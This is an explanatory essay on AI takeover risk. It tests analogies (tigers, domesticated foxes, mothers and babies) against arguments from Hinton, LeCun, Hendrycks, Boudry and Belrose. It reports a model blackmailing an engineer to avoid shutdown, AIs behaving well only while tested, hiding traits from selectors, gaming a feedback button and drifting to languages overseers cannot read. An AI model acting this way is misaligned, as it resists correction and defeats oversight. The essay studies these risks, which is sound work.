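A large group of AIs that learned from one another and worked together well might become hard to control before any one of them was a superintelligence, which is a reason to watch groups of AIs as well as individual systems. Carlsmith notes that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology, such as countries and companies, and that non-human agents could form groups and build technology too.

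The parallel has limits. Averaging works between copies that started as the same network and have stayed similar, so unrelated systems from two companies cannot pool their learning this way. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human knowledge advances partly because people disagree and check one another's work. And much of humanity's power lies in things people already hold, such as mines, factories and the legal right to give orders. Gorillas never had any of these to defend, but an AI would have to take them from people or be given them.

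Carlsmith gives more weight to a difference between the two cases: people will build AI themselves, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He leaves open whether this will give people enough control. Evolution favoured the people who left the most descendants, yet people invented contraception. He bases his estimate of the risk on a separate six-premise argument about power-seeking. In April 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

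Carlsmith still finds the species comparison useful. In a 2024 passage that AI Impacts quotes, he writes that if he has only two sentences to explain the risk, he often says that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

### Would a more intelligent machine want to dominate?

Yann LeCun objects that even if AI could have the kind of power over people that people have over gorillas, it would not want to use that power. He made this argument most fully in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador.

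LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. They argue that intelligence doesn't supply the goal itself. In living things, the goal came from natural selection, which built the urge to survive and reproduce into even the simplest nervous systems. Intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. People tend to assume that intelligence and dominance go together because our ancestors were social and often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank and so have more offspring. AI never went through natural selection, so it did not need to evolve a survival instinct, and it can serve whatever goals people give it.

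LeCun and Zador argue that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, citing two intelligent animals, orangutans and Asian elephants. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species, however, fight over females. LeCun and Zador suggest that if we had evolved from orangutans, we might not see an inevitable link between intelligence and wanting to be in charge.

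In a later social media post, LeCun predicted that humans would remain the "apex species". According to The Decoder, he argued that humans and AI could live in symbiosis because AI would not have survival or reproduction as its main goal, and nobody would design it to compete with people for the same resources.

Some of the biology is shaky. Sapolsky (2026), in *Testosterone is grossly misunderstood*, explains that testosterone neither ensures dominance nor simply triggers aggression. The Sumatran Orangutan Society's *Study warns against using orangutans to explain human aggression* reports 2026 research on how flexible orangutan reproduction is, and objects to writers who use apes to justify claims about human nature. But LeCun and Zador's main point doesn't depend on testosterone. Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, yet only the males regularly fight for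 rank, so intelligence doesn't explain the difference.

The usual reply, the subgoal argument, is that an AI could seek control without any drive to dominate, because control helps with almost any task. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) connects this argument with the difficulty of specifying exactly what we want. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. An AI with a similarly mistaken goal would have a reason to resist correction.

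LeCun and Zador themselves define intelligence as skill in the pursuit of a goal, so a more intelligent agent should be better at noticing that money, access and freedom from interference would help. The road builders in Sutskever's example have no urge to dominate hedgehogs, but that doesn't protect the hedgehogs. LeCun's objection therefore counts against the idea that a clever machine would be ambitious in the way a young male baboon is, but much less against the possibility that it would disregard people.

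A story Hinton told in the Bartlett interview shows how little the two scenarios might differ from outside. He imagined a company with a very dumb chief executive, "probably the son of the former CEO", who has a very smart assistant. He suggests things and she makes them work, so he feels in charge. In the bad scenario, she asks herself why they need him. LeCun also compares AI to a clever member of staff, but he assumes that the staff member will never ask that question.

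In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Maarten Boudry rejects the subgoal reply as weak and speculative. He points to chess computers, which developers have been improving for decades. They now play far better than any grandmaster but have not become any harder to control. In his view, a desire for self-preservation has to come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

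The chess example shows that skill alone doesn't make a program resist being switched off. But it doesn't test the subgoal argument, because a chess program plans moves on a board, and the board contains no off switch. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that such a program has no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world. Carlsmith restricts his argument to systems that outperform the best people at powerful tasks such as science or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. A chess engine meets neither the first condition nor the last. Researchers still disagree about how strongly systems that meet all three would tend to seek power.

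### Could competition make AI selfish?

Another way to answer LeCun is to deny that AI escapes natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this selection is already under way. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, meaning that they will pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

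For the first premise, Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, applies them to AI: many developers make many different systems, and competition decides which features become common. For the second premise, the paper gives examples from nature, such as chimpanzees that attack neighbouring communities and lions that kill cubs.

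Hendrycks also describes how this could happen in business. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its own agent not to get caught. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it does better when doing so is profitable, and other companies copy the rival's approach. Meanwhile, managers who have checked an agent's work for months without finding a mistake stop checking, because checking costs money. Later they give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. A company that refuses to do this loses business to those that do. No one wants a selfish AI or sets out to give up control, and a few developers who build considerate systems can't prevent the outcome if less considerate systems outcompete theirs.

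The comparison with human power does not explain how AI systems would acquire factories and institutions, which people now control. Competition would give people a reason to hand over that control.

In their reply in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The broad sense covers any process that meets the three conditions, including a breeder's choice of which dogs have puppies, while the narrow sense covers only blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes selection in the broad sense, but then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of blind selection. Breeders, for example, have used selection to make many dogs meek.

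So the important question is who controls reproduction. People decided which models to build, release and withdraw. GPT-5 did not come about because GPT-4 competed in the wild and left slightly altered copies of itself. Engineers also redesign systems in large steps and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas evolution mostly works through small changes that pass from parent to offspring.

Competition between companies does not necessarily favour dangerous products either. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) gives the example of aviation, a fiercely competitive industry that has become much safer because passengers care about safety. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became very safe. Even hostile governments seeking killer robots do not want ones that attack their makers.

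The distinction between blind and guided selection is sound, so "AI evolves" doesn't imply "AI will be selfish". The examples from industry are less convincing. By Boudry's own account, nuclear power became safe mainly because a frightened public demanded strict regulation, which is a reason to regulate AI rather than trust the market. In aviation, the people who choose the airline are the ones who die in a crash, whereas a company that buys an AI agent may be content with one that cheats other people on its behalf. Buyers will reject agents that harm them, but Hendrycks's example of the agent that mustn't get caught is about harm to everyone else.

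Guided selection also depends on what the selectors can see. An AI that understood how people were choosing between systems might hide the traits they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would already need to be selfish to do this, so the objection assumes what it is meant to explain. Their reply works against Hendrycks's argument, which needs selection to create the selfishness, but not against the subgoal argument, in which an AI with an unselfish but mistaken goal would have a reason to hide it from anyone who might change it. Boudry and Friederich say that instrumental convergence is outside the scope of their paper.

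They do agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AIs could copy themselves and compete without human supervision, selection would be blind and the result could be gravely dangerous. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI development is moving closer to this. As Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) explains, the three contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment.

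One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry answers that people still set the tests. An older program, Tierra, is closer to an ecosystem. Its digital organisms copied themselves, competed for memory and processing time, and evolved parasites and deception that nobody had asked for, though only inside a sealed environment.

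Müller and his co-authors also object that breeders of cattle or maize change traits such as milk yield and stalk size, which don't affect whether people can control the result, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets people stay in control. They add that there is no single breeder when anyone can download and modify a system. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops never had a single breeder either, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AIs will end up selfish. That may be true of the average AI, but it is less reassuring if a single line that copies itself successfully is enough to cause trouble. Boudry thinks somebody will probably release self-copying AI at some point, by accident or on purpose.

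People would then struggle to get rid of it. Any measure that removed most of the copies would leave the ones best at evading it, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. He admits in a footnote that there is one exception. Late in the last ice age, human hunters drove several species of large animals to extinction, in a contest between a uniquely intelligent species with technology and "several large and dumb animals". He thinks people would do better than those animals did because they would have well-behaved AIs on their side. This assumes that developers know how to make such AIs.

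## What does raising a tiger cub imply about training an AI?

Boudry hopes that well-behaved AIs would protect people from dangerous ones, but this requires developers to know how to produce well-behaved AIs. The owner of a tiger cub has a similar problem, because the owner can't predict much about how the cub will behave as an adult from how it plays now. Hinton has reworded this comparison several times, and he claims more in the later versions than in the first.

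In April 2025 he told CBS News viewers to worry unless they could be "very sure" that the cub would not want to kill them when it grew up. The warning puts the burden of proof on the owner, for whom not knowing is reason enough to worry. It doesn't include odds that the cub will want to kill its owner.

That July the journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed Hinton on stage, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Hinton now called AI "a tiger cub that can already blackmail you", referring to a language model that had threatened an engineer who was about to switch it off. Thompson asked whether there was a 20 per cent chance that the tiger would eat its owner in the next 20 years. Hinton had just called all such numbers gut feelings, but he said that seemed a good bet, and agreed that he meant a 20 per cent chance that it devours everyone. When Thompson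 asked how this would happen, Hinton said the question was whether digital intelligences are a better form of intelligence than people, and pointed again to the advantage that copying gives them.

On 26 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Hinton said the owner of a tiger cub has only two choices. The first is to train it, but reports differ on the aim. In *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025), the owner trains the tiger "so that it doesn't attack you". In RT's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, the owner trains it "so it never wants to kill you". The second choice in both reports is to get rid of the tiger, and Hinton added that this is impossible with AI.

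The difference in wording matters, though it may only come from translation. Bars keep a tiger from attacking anyone, whatever it wants, but if the door were open, a tiger that never wants to kill would be much safer. RT's version is closer to what Hinton said on CBS, and it requires far more of the trainer.

At the Starmus festival in October 2026, Hinton used the tiger mainly to introduce the comparison to a mother and baby. Magdaleno reports that he also described a "Volkswagen effect", named after the company that rigged its cars to pass emissions tests. An AI that notices it is being tested might behave well until the test is over.

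### Where the likeness holds

| Tiger cub | AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Playful, and too small to do much harm | Today's systems | Less well since Hinton added the blackmail |
| Grows to full size within a few years | Each generation is more capable than the last | A cub grows by itself, whereas developers have to build each new model |
| Adult tigers sometimes kill people | Superintelligence | Nobody has seen a superintelligence |
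| The owner can't tell what the adult will want | Developers can't be sure what a more capable system will aim for | Well |
| The adult is stronger than its owner | A superintelligence would be more intelligent than people | Badly |

The last row is the most serious mismatch. An adult tiger can easily overpower its keeper, but it can't work out how to open the lock on its enclosure or persuade a visitor to do it, so zoos can keep tigers for decades. If AI were like a tiger in this respect, staying in control would mostly require good cages. The comparison conveys fast growth and uncertainty about what the adult will be like, but it leaves out the risk of being outwitted, which is central to Hinton's case. He used another comparison for that in Shanghai, saying that people would be like three-year-olds and AIs like adults, who find it easy to manipulate a three-year-old.

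In another respect, the comparison is too alarming. Everyone knows that a tiger cub grows into a dangerous animal, but what AI will become is still an open question. A closer comparison would be a fast-growing cub of an unknown species. Its owner would still have good reason to be careful, but could not look up how the adults behave.

A tiger's motives also have a different origin from an AI's. Hinton told Thompson that language models would get a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them." People can weaken an instinct by breeding. But if an AI agent wants to survive only because survival helps with its task, weakening that wish may not last, because the next time the agent plans, it can work out again that survival helps.

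### Captive tigers

On 20 September 2025 a tiger killed Ryan Easley, who ran a tiger preserve near Hugo, Oklahoma, during a show. Easley had raised the tiger from a cub, according to ABC News (2025), and the sheriff said that nobody "other than God above" knew what made it attack. In NewsNation's *Tiger ‘didn’t want to kill’ handler Ryan Easley, wildlife biologist says*, the biologist Forrest Galante called the mauling a mistake. If he is right, Hinton's condition on CBS is too weak, because an owner could be correct that the tiger doesn't want to kill anyone and still be killed by it.

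Figures on how often this happens are poor. Nyhus, Tilson and Tomlinson (2003), in *Dangerous animals in captivity*, searched 30 international media sources and some other documents for 1998 to 2001 and found 59 incidents in which captive tigers had reportedly injured or killed people. In the United States, seven people died and at least 27 were injured, and all but one of the fatal attacks involved privately owned tigers or private facilities. Visitors made up 42 per cent of the victims. Nyhus and colleagues concluded that the victims had underestimated the danger. Big cats have large heads, big eyes and round ears, as babies do, and *The Ultimate List of the Most Frightening and Disgusting Animals* suggests that their appeal may lead people to underestimate the threat, so that part of Hinton's image is sound.

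Counts that rely on news reports miss unreported attacks and can list the same attack twice. Born Free USA lists Easley's death under 22 September in *Tiger Kills Handler in Oklahoma* (2025) and again under 23 September in *Oklahoma Tiger Handler Fatally Attacked During Show* (2025). The campaign group Humane World for Animals lists 20 deaths from all big cats in the United States between 1990 and at least the middle of 2012, which is less than one a year. Nyhus and colleagues counted seven deaths from tigers alone in four years, or 1.75 a year.

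National Geographic reports that even government officials don't know how many big cats Americans keep, so nobody can calculate a reliable attack rate. As an illustration, if there were 5,000 captive tigers in the country around 2000, an often-quoted figure, then 1.75 deaths a year would be about one death a year for every 2,900 tigers. A tiger that lived for 20 years would have roughly a 0.7 per cent chance of killing somebody.

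That is far below Hinton's 20 per cent, but it is no reason to worry less about AI. Most captive tigers spend their lives behind bars, which keeps the figure low, so we can learn very little from it about the danger of an adult tiger loose in the house.

### Hand-raised wolves and farm foxes

Taming and domestication can both make an animal safer to live with. Taming changes one animal's behaviour through rearing, while domestication changes a population's inherited traits through breeding, so a hand-raised tiger is at best tame. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur animals, makes the same distinction, arguing that a formal definition of domestication should leave out the effects of an animal's own experience.

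Tigers have no domesticated relatives of the same size to compare them with, but wolves can be compared with dogs. In *Comparing the tractability of young hand-raised wolves (Canis lupus) and dogs*, Ujfalussy, Virányi and colleagues (2020) tested 16 hand-raised wolves and 11 similarly raised dogs at ages from 3 to 24 weeks. The tests involved calling the animals, asking them to sit for food, brushing them, putting muzzles on them and having them fetch a paper ball.

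In much of this the wolves did about as well as the dogs. They came just as quickly when called until they were 12 weeks old, though they were slower at 16 and 24 weeks, and they accepted the muzzle as easily. But when the experimenter tried to take back the ball, 4 of the 16 wolves became aggressive, and none of the dogs did. Ujfalussy and colleagues think wolves are harder to handle mainly when a person comes between them and something they want. They also tested 12 puppies raised by their own mothers, which fetched and came when called as well as the hand-raised ones, so the dogs apparently didn't need a special upbringing to be cooperative.

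The study was small, many of the wolves moved to an animal park before the later tests, and wolves and dogs may develop at different speeds. It also ended before the animals were adults. But it is more useful for thinking about AI than the tiger attacks, because it shows how a test can mislead. Someone who had only called these wolves over for food might have thought they behaved like dogs. An AI could look equally cooperative in tests where its goals never conflict with what its overseers want.

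Wolves may become fond of people all the same. For *Human‐directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation* (2022), Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues raised wolves and dogs identically and gave them a test that psychologists use to study how infants respond to a caregiver and a stranger. The wolves could tell the two apart and were less stressed when the familiar person returned. Gácsi and colleagues objected that the animals had had several caregivers and so could not have formed a proper attachment to the one in the test. The reply, in *Commentary by Gácsi et al. (2023) highlights general misconceptions*, is that this caregiver had spent more time with them than anyone else. *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity* reports that hand-reared wolves are friendly to people in general, but advises strangers to be careful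 because the wolves are both drawn to them and afraid of them.

Breeding can change an animal more than rearing can. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment with silver foxes to learn how wolves had become dogs (Dugatkin, 2018, *The silver fox domestication experiment*). His student Lyudmila Trut, who later took over the experiment, writes in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that Belyaev thought behaviour was rooted in biology. He reasoned that selecting for tameness would therefore also select for changes in hormones and brain chemistry, which might alter the rest of the animal.

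*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (Kistner, Zink and colleagues, 2021) describes how Belyaev bred tame foxes, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. In each generation, the experimenters bred only about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females, chosen for their friendliness to people. By the sixth generation, 2 per cent of the foxes were "elite" animals that sought people out and licked them as dogs do. The share is now about 70 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. To check that the tameness was inherited, the team moved embryos between tame and aggressive females, and the cubs behaved like their genetic mothers.

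Some of the tame foxes also had floppy ears and curly tails. Belyaev's followers concluded that selecting for tameness alone produces the whole set of traits that domestic animals tend to share. Later researchers have disputed this, mostly because the foxes were not wild to begin with. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019) traces them to eastern Canada, and *Human Social Evolution* notes that breeders had kept the line in captivity for about 50 years. Kistner and colleagues measured 73 skulls and found that the tame foxes differed little from farm foxes not bred for tameness. Both groups differed from wild foxes about three times as much as they differed from each other. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* points out that such traits even appeared in a line the Russians bred for aggression.

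None of this casts much doubt on the foxes' tameness, but it makes the speed at which they became tame less impressive. Farmers had probably removed the most aggressive animals long before 1959, and *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* infers from the quick response that the genetic variation was already there. Nobody knows how many generations it would take to do the same with tigers. The dispute over the ears and skulls is also relevant to AI, because Belyaev's team chose the foxes by one simple test of behaviour, and sixty years later biologists still disagree about what else that selection changed.

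### Which of these does AI training resemble?

Training a neural network has something in common with both rearing and breeding. In an October 2025 interview with Jon Stewart (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), Hinton gave the example of a network that recognises birds. An engineer could in principle set its connections by hand, so that some units detect edges and others combine the edges into something like a beak. In practice, the network learns these steps from examples.

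The usual method begins with random connection strengths. Let *L* be the network's error on some examples, such as how badly it predicts the next word. For each connection strength *w*, the computer works out how *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, a quantity written ∂*L*/∂*w*. It then changes *w* a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The computer does this for billions of connections at once, and repeats it a great many times with new examples.

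| | Rearing a tiger cub | Breeding foxes | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One animal's habits | A population's inherited traits | The connection strengths of one network, which developers can copy |
| Starting point | Drives inherited from wild tigers | Farm foxes, some calmer than others | Random numbers |
| What people do | Feed, handle, reward and punish | Choose which animals have young | Adjust every connection to improve a score |
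| What they can see inside | Very little | Very little, though they can now read the genes | Every number, but often not what it means |
| If it goes wrong | They have a dangerous animal | They don't breed from that animal | They can go back to an earlier version |

A tiger cub inherits its ancestors' hunting behaviour, while a language model starts as random numbers with no drives. This is a strong point against the comparison, but it holds only at the very start of training. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, so it is no longer blank when they train it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Hinton told Thompson that nobody had trained the blackmailing model to blackmail, and that it had learned to do so from text on the internet. The text is somewhat like a cub's ancestry, and the later training is more like its upbringing. But the text comes from human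 beings, who have written about blackmail and also about why it is wrong.

A new network starts from random numbers, so it lacks a tiger's drives, but it also lacks the social drives of a child. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that children mostly grow up kind because evolution gave them those social drives, and that parents deserve about as much credit for this as for their children's four-chambered hearts. He allows for exceptions such as neglect and lead poisoning.

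### The case for optimism

The essay that Byrnes was answering is by the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. They think the differences between training a network and bringing up a living creature favour the developers. Byrnes quotes most of their argument, and Ryan Greenblatt quotes the last step and the conclusion in a comment under Byrnes's post. It is roughly this:

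1. Parents can't observe or edit a child's brain. They have to rely on rewards, punishments and example, yet most people turn out reasonably well.

2. Developers can read and change every connection in a network, and can calculate which changes will produce the behaviour they want.

3. Developers also control everything the network sees. They can wipe its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

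4. A secret plan to kill people would take up connections that could be doing useful work, so training would tend to dismantle it.

5. Each generation of controllable AIs can help to control the next.

Conclusion: even AI that is more capable than people will be easier to control than people are.

No tiger owner has had advantages like these, and anyone who uses the tiger cub to argue that training must fail has to account for them. The weak point is step 2, where the calculation finds changes that improve the network's score on the training examples. That score depends on what the network does, regardless of why it does it.

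Sam Marks gives an example in another comment. Suppose that throughout training, people press a thumbs-up button whenever an AI has pleased them, and only then. One network might learn to aim at making people happy and another at getting the button pressed. If both give the same answers, *L* is the same for both, and the formula above gives no reason to prefer the first. The two networks will behave differently only when there is a way to get the button pressed without pleasing anyone. Marks doesn't claim to know which aim a network would learn. The main reply to the optimists is that developers don't know either. Like Belyaev, they select for behaviour without knowing which motives produce it.

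Byrnes doubts step 4 for AI that learns the way a brain does, because a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. Belrose replied that the argument covers any system whose connections developers adjust directly. Developers can also interrupt a system's reasoning, return it to an earlier state or make it explain itself in human language. They may lose the last of these options. In Tenerife, Hinton warned that AI systems may move to more efficient languages that people can't follow, and he didn't think much time was left to intervene while people still understood them.

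Step 5 depends on what "controllable" means. Greenblatt accepts the step if each generation can make the next one share its aims. But he says that if people can only contain each new generation with monitoring and safeguards, control may fail once the AIs do work too hard for people to check.

LeCun made the optimistic case in a May 2024 post on X, where he compared worrying about how to control superintelligent AI to worrying in 1925 about how to make transatlantic jets safe. He argued that nobody could have made jets safe before the jet engine existed, and that flying later became extremely safe through decades of careful engineering, without any magic formula. He added that there was plenty of time, because nobody yet had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. That claim is hard to defend now that AI systems solve problems posed by Paul Erdős. The rest of the comparison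 is better, because it suggests that developers can work on safety through careful engineering instead of just hoping that the cub turns out well.

Byrnes had already argued in 2023 that a language model's behaviour is harder to explain than an aeroplane's. If an aeroplane tends to pitch to the left when the air pressure is low, its designers can probably find out why fairly soon, but a satisfying explanation of why a language model answers "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades. Kaj Sotala, in reply, expected good tools for finding such explanations in less than ten years. Byrnes's closer parallel for training a model is plant breeding, where a breeder can produce a cabbage that needs less water without knowing why its stalks have turned a strange colour.

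The history of jets also shows that careful engineering needs realistic tests and a chance to learn from failures. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. The manufacturer then changed the design. This worked because the airline industry survived its first failures, and because a fuselage behaves the same way in a tank as it does in the sky. Hinton's Volkswagen effect is the possibility that an AI would behave differently in tests than in use. If a superintelligence escaped human control, people might not get the chance to build a corrected version.

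LeCun's comparison is a good guide to what developers should aim for, but it doesn't show that they have achieved it yet. The more developers can explain why a network does what it does, the more their position resembles that of the people who fixed the Comet rather than Belyaev's.

### Train it or get rid of it

Taken literally, the animal evidence supports not raising a tiger at all. Rearing a tiger doesn't make it safe, and breeding a safe one would take generations, which is longer than the owner has. Hinton made much the same point in Shanghai, where he said that keeping a tiger as a pet is generally a bad idea.

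People usually keep tigers in enclosures and restrict who may own them, options that his two choices leave out. Nyhus and colleagues called for regulation in 2003. In 2022 the United States banned people from keeping big cats as pets and stopped exhibitors from letting the public handle cubs. Cages would work less well on an AI more intelligent than its keepers, but rules about who may build powerful AI, and under what conditions, don't depend on outwitting it. Hinton wants regulation too. He complained on CBS that the big companies were lobbying for less of it, and said they should use about a third of their computing power for safety research.

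Hinton chooses training for AI. He told Jin and Qian that each country should do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results, since no government wants AI to take over. According to TMTPost's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Raises Alarm on AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, the work on making AI benevolent would ideally be separate from the work on making it more intelligent, so that countries could share the first without revealing the second. But training one tiger well doesn't protect people from other tigers, so other developers would have to use the results too. Byrnes thinks a takeover would be likely even if there were an easy way to control AI, because some people would build ambitious, independent systems anyway.

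Hinton has given two reasons for his claim that people can't get rid of AI. The first is that an advanced AI would talk its operators out of switching it off. That may be true of an AI that matches the grown tiger, but the choice he offered was about a cub. The second is that AI has too many benefits to give up, as he said at Starmus. TMTPost mentions healthcare, education and climate science. These benefits are a reason people won't want to get rid of AI, rather than a reason they can't. That prediction may well be correct, given how much money and national rivalry are involved, but nothing in the tiger comparison supports it.

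Some benefits of AI, such as reading hospital scans, also don't require superintelligence. Unlike a tiger cub, an AI model doesn't become more powerful unless somebody spends a great deal of money on training. People could therefore keep the systems they have and delay building more capable ones until they understood them better. Hinton's two choices don't include this option. He thinks AI is here to stay and will become too powerful to contain, so he needs it to have no wish to harm people even when nobody could stop it. That is why he turned to the comparison with a mother and her baby.

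## How does a baby influence its mother, and is that control?

Hinton first brought up the mother and baby to explain why people should not expect to control AI. In May 2023, he told Lazarus about this one exception and immediately explained what makes it special: the mother "is wired so that she can't stand the baby crying", she cares a lot about the baby's welfare, and the two are much closer in intelligence than people and future AI systems would be.

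The same interview includes a baby that keeps dropping its spoon for its mother to pick up, but this baby stands for the AI and its subgoal of getting more control. Later that year, Hinton told Rothman that nobody knows how to prevent AIs from ever wanting to take control.

Within one interview, Hinton used a baby to represent both the people who might lose control and the machine that might take it. The two uses don't contradict each other, because he was making separate points. But the spoon example is the more natural comparison, because people make AI as parents make a child. In the other example, the AI is the mother and the people who made it are her baby.

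The spoon game also suggests that a baby has little control over its mother. She can end the game whenever she likes by refusing to pick the spoon up or by taking it away. The baby may not even be thinking about her. The psychologist Jean Piaget watched his ten-month-old son Laurent drop one object after another from different positions, and concluded that the boy was experimenting with how things fall.

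### Crying and a round face

A newborn can influence its mother by crying, though it can't plan to. For *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry* (2017), Bornstein, Putnick and colleagues observed 684 first-time mothers in 11 countries, including Kenya, Argentina and South Korea, and sorted their responses to their babies' crying into five kinds. The mothers tended to pick the baby up and hold it, or to talk to it. They were less likely to kiss it, distract it, or feed, wipe or change it. The pattern hardly differed between countries.

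The team also scanned the brains of 43 new mothers in the United States while they listened to their own babies crying. The crying produced more activity than a neutral noise did in areas that prepare movement and speech, as if the mothers were preparing to respond as the mothers in the other study did. Scans of 44 Chinese mothers gave a similar result. In that group, though, a baby's laugh and a woman's crying also activated parts of the movement area, so some of the response may be to emotional voices in general.

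In a statement, NIH, the American medical research agency where Bornstein worked, called the mothers' responses "hard-wired", a term close to Hinton's. The scans don't quite establish that, because the mothers had already spent months looking after a baby, and women without that experience responded differently in a small Italian comparison. Both biology and practice could have shaped the response.

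Crying doesn't always help the baby, either. Bornstein and colleagues note that infants who cry in a famine get better care and are more likely to survive, but that crying sometimes provokes neglect or maltreatment. Hinton's remarks about the mother help explain how crying can do both, because being unable to stand the crying is a different motive from caring about the baby. A mother who only wanted the noise to stop could leave the house or harm the baby, whereas one who cares about the baby will try to find out what is wrong. On most days either motive leads her to pick the baby up, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which one she has, just as it doesn't for the two networks in Sam Marks's example. The baby's safety therefore depends mainly on the mother caring about it, and she learns from the crying when to act.

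Babies also affect adults by how they look. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz used the term "baby schema" for a set of features, such as a large head, big eyes, chubby cheeks and a small nose, that people find cute and that make them want to look after whoever has them. *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women* (Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, 2009) tested this by altering photographs of 17 babies to make one version of each with more of these features and one with fewer. Sixteen women without children viewed the originals and altered versions, 51 pictures in all, while their brains were scanned. The women rated the rounder, bigger-eyed faces as cuter, and these faces also produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small brain region involved in anticipating rewards.

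Glocker and colleagues concluded that the response promotes care "regardless of kinship", which would explain why people also want to look after puppies and buy teddy bears. Their study was small and included no men, and activity in a reward region doesn't show that someone would do the work of caring for a baby. But the study weakens one of Hinton's reservations. A photograph has no intelligence, yet it can set off part of the response, so a mother and baby don't need to be close in intelligence for it to work. They aren't very close anyway, unless we count what the baby will be able to do as an adult.

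### What the mother's brain has to supply

A baby's signals help it only if the adult's brain is ready to respond with care. In *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain*, a review of research on parents' brains, Feller, McGinity and Cafferty (2025) point out that nurturing is rarely an animal's "default setting". An animal that cared for every infant it met would have less time and energy to feed itself and find a mate.

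In rats, hormonal changes around birth lead a new mother to lick her pups and carry them back to the nest straight away. Oestrogen and progesterone rise during pregnancy and then fall sharply, which affects a part of the brain called the medial preoptic area. A female that has never been pregnant starts caring for pups only after living with them for a while, but she starts sooner if experimenters have put oestrogen into that part of her brain.

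The hormones seem to matter more for starting the behaviour than for keeping it going. Rats whose ovaries were removed within a day of giving birth licked their pups much less than other mothers did. When researchers waited two or three days to operate, the surgery no longer eliminated the behaviour. Feller and colleagues suggest that by then the brain's reward system may be enough to sustain it.

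Pregnancy changes human brains too. *Pregnancy leads to long-lasting changes in human brain structure* (2016) compared scans of women from before and after their first pregnancy. The women had lost grey matter in regions used for understanding other people, so consistently that the changes alone showed which women had been pregnant. The size of the loss also predicted how attached they were to their babies, though other researchers have not always found this link. According to *Mapping the effects of pregnancy on resting state brain activity*, changes in the brain's structure and networks correlate with levels of a form of oestrogen in the last three months of pregnancy.

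But no single hormone makes a person devoted to a baby. Bos, Spencer and Montoya (2018), in *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces*, gave 23 childless women oxytocin, which helps bring on labour and is popularly known as the bonding hormone. It weakened the women's brain responses to babies' faces, though the researchers had expected it to strengthen them. Fathers and adoptive parents become devoted to babies without having been pregnant.

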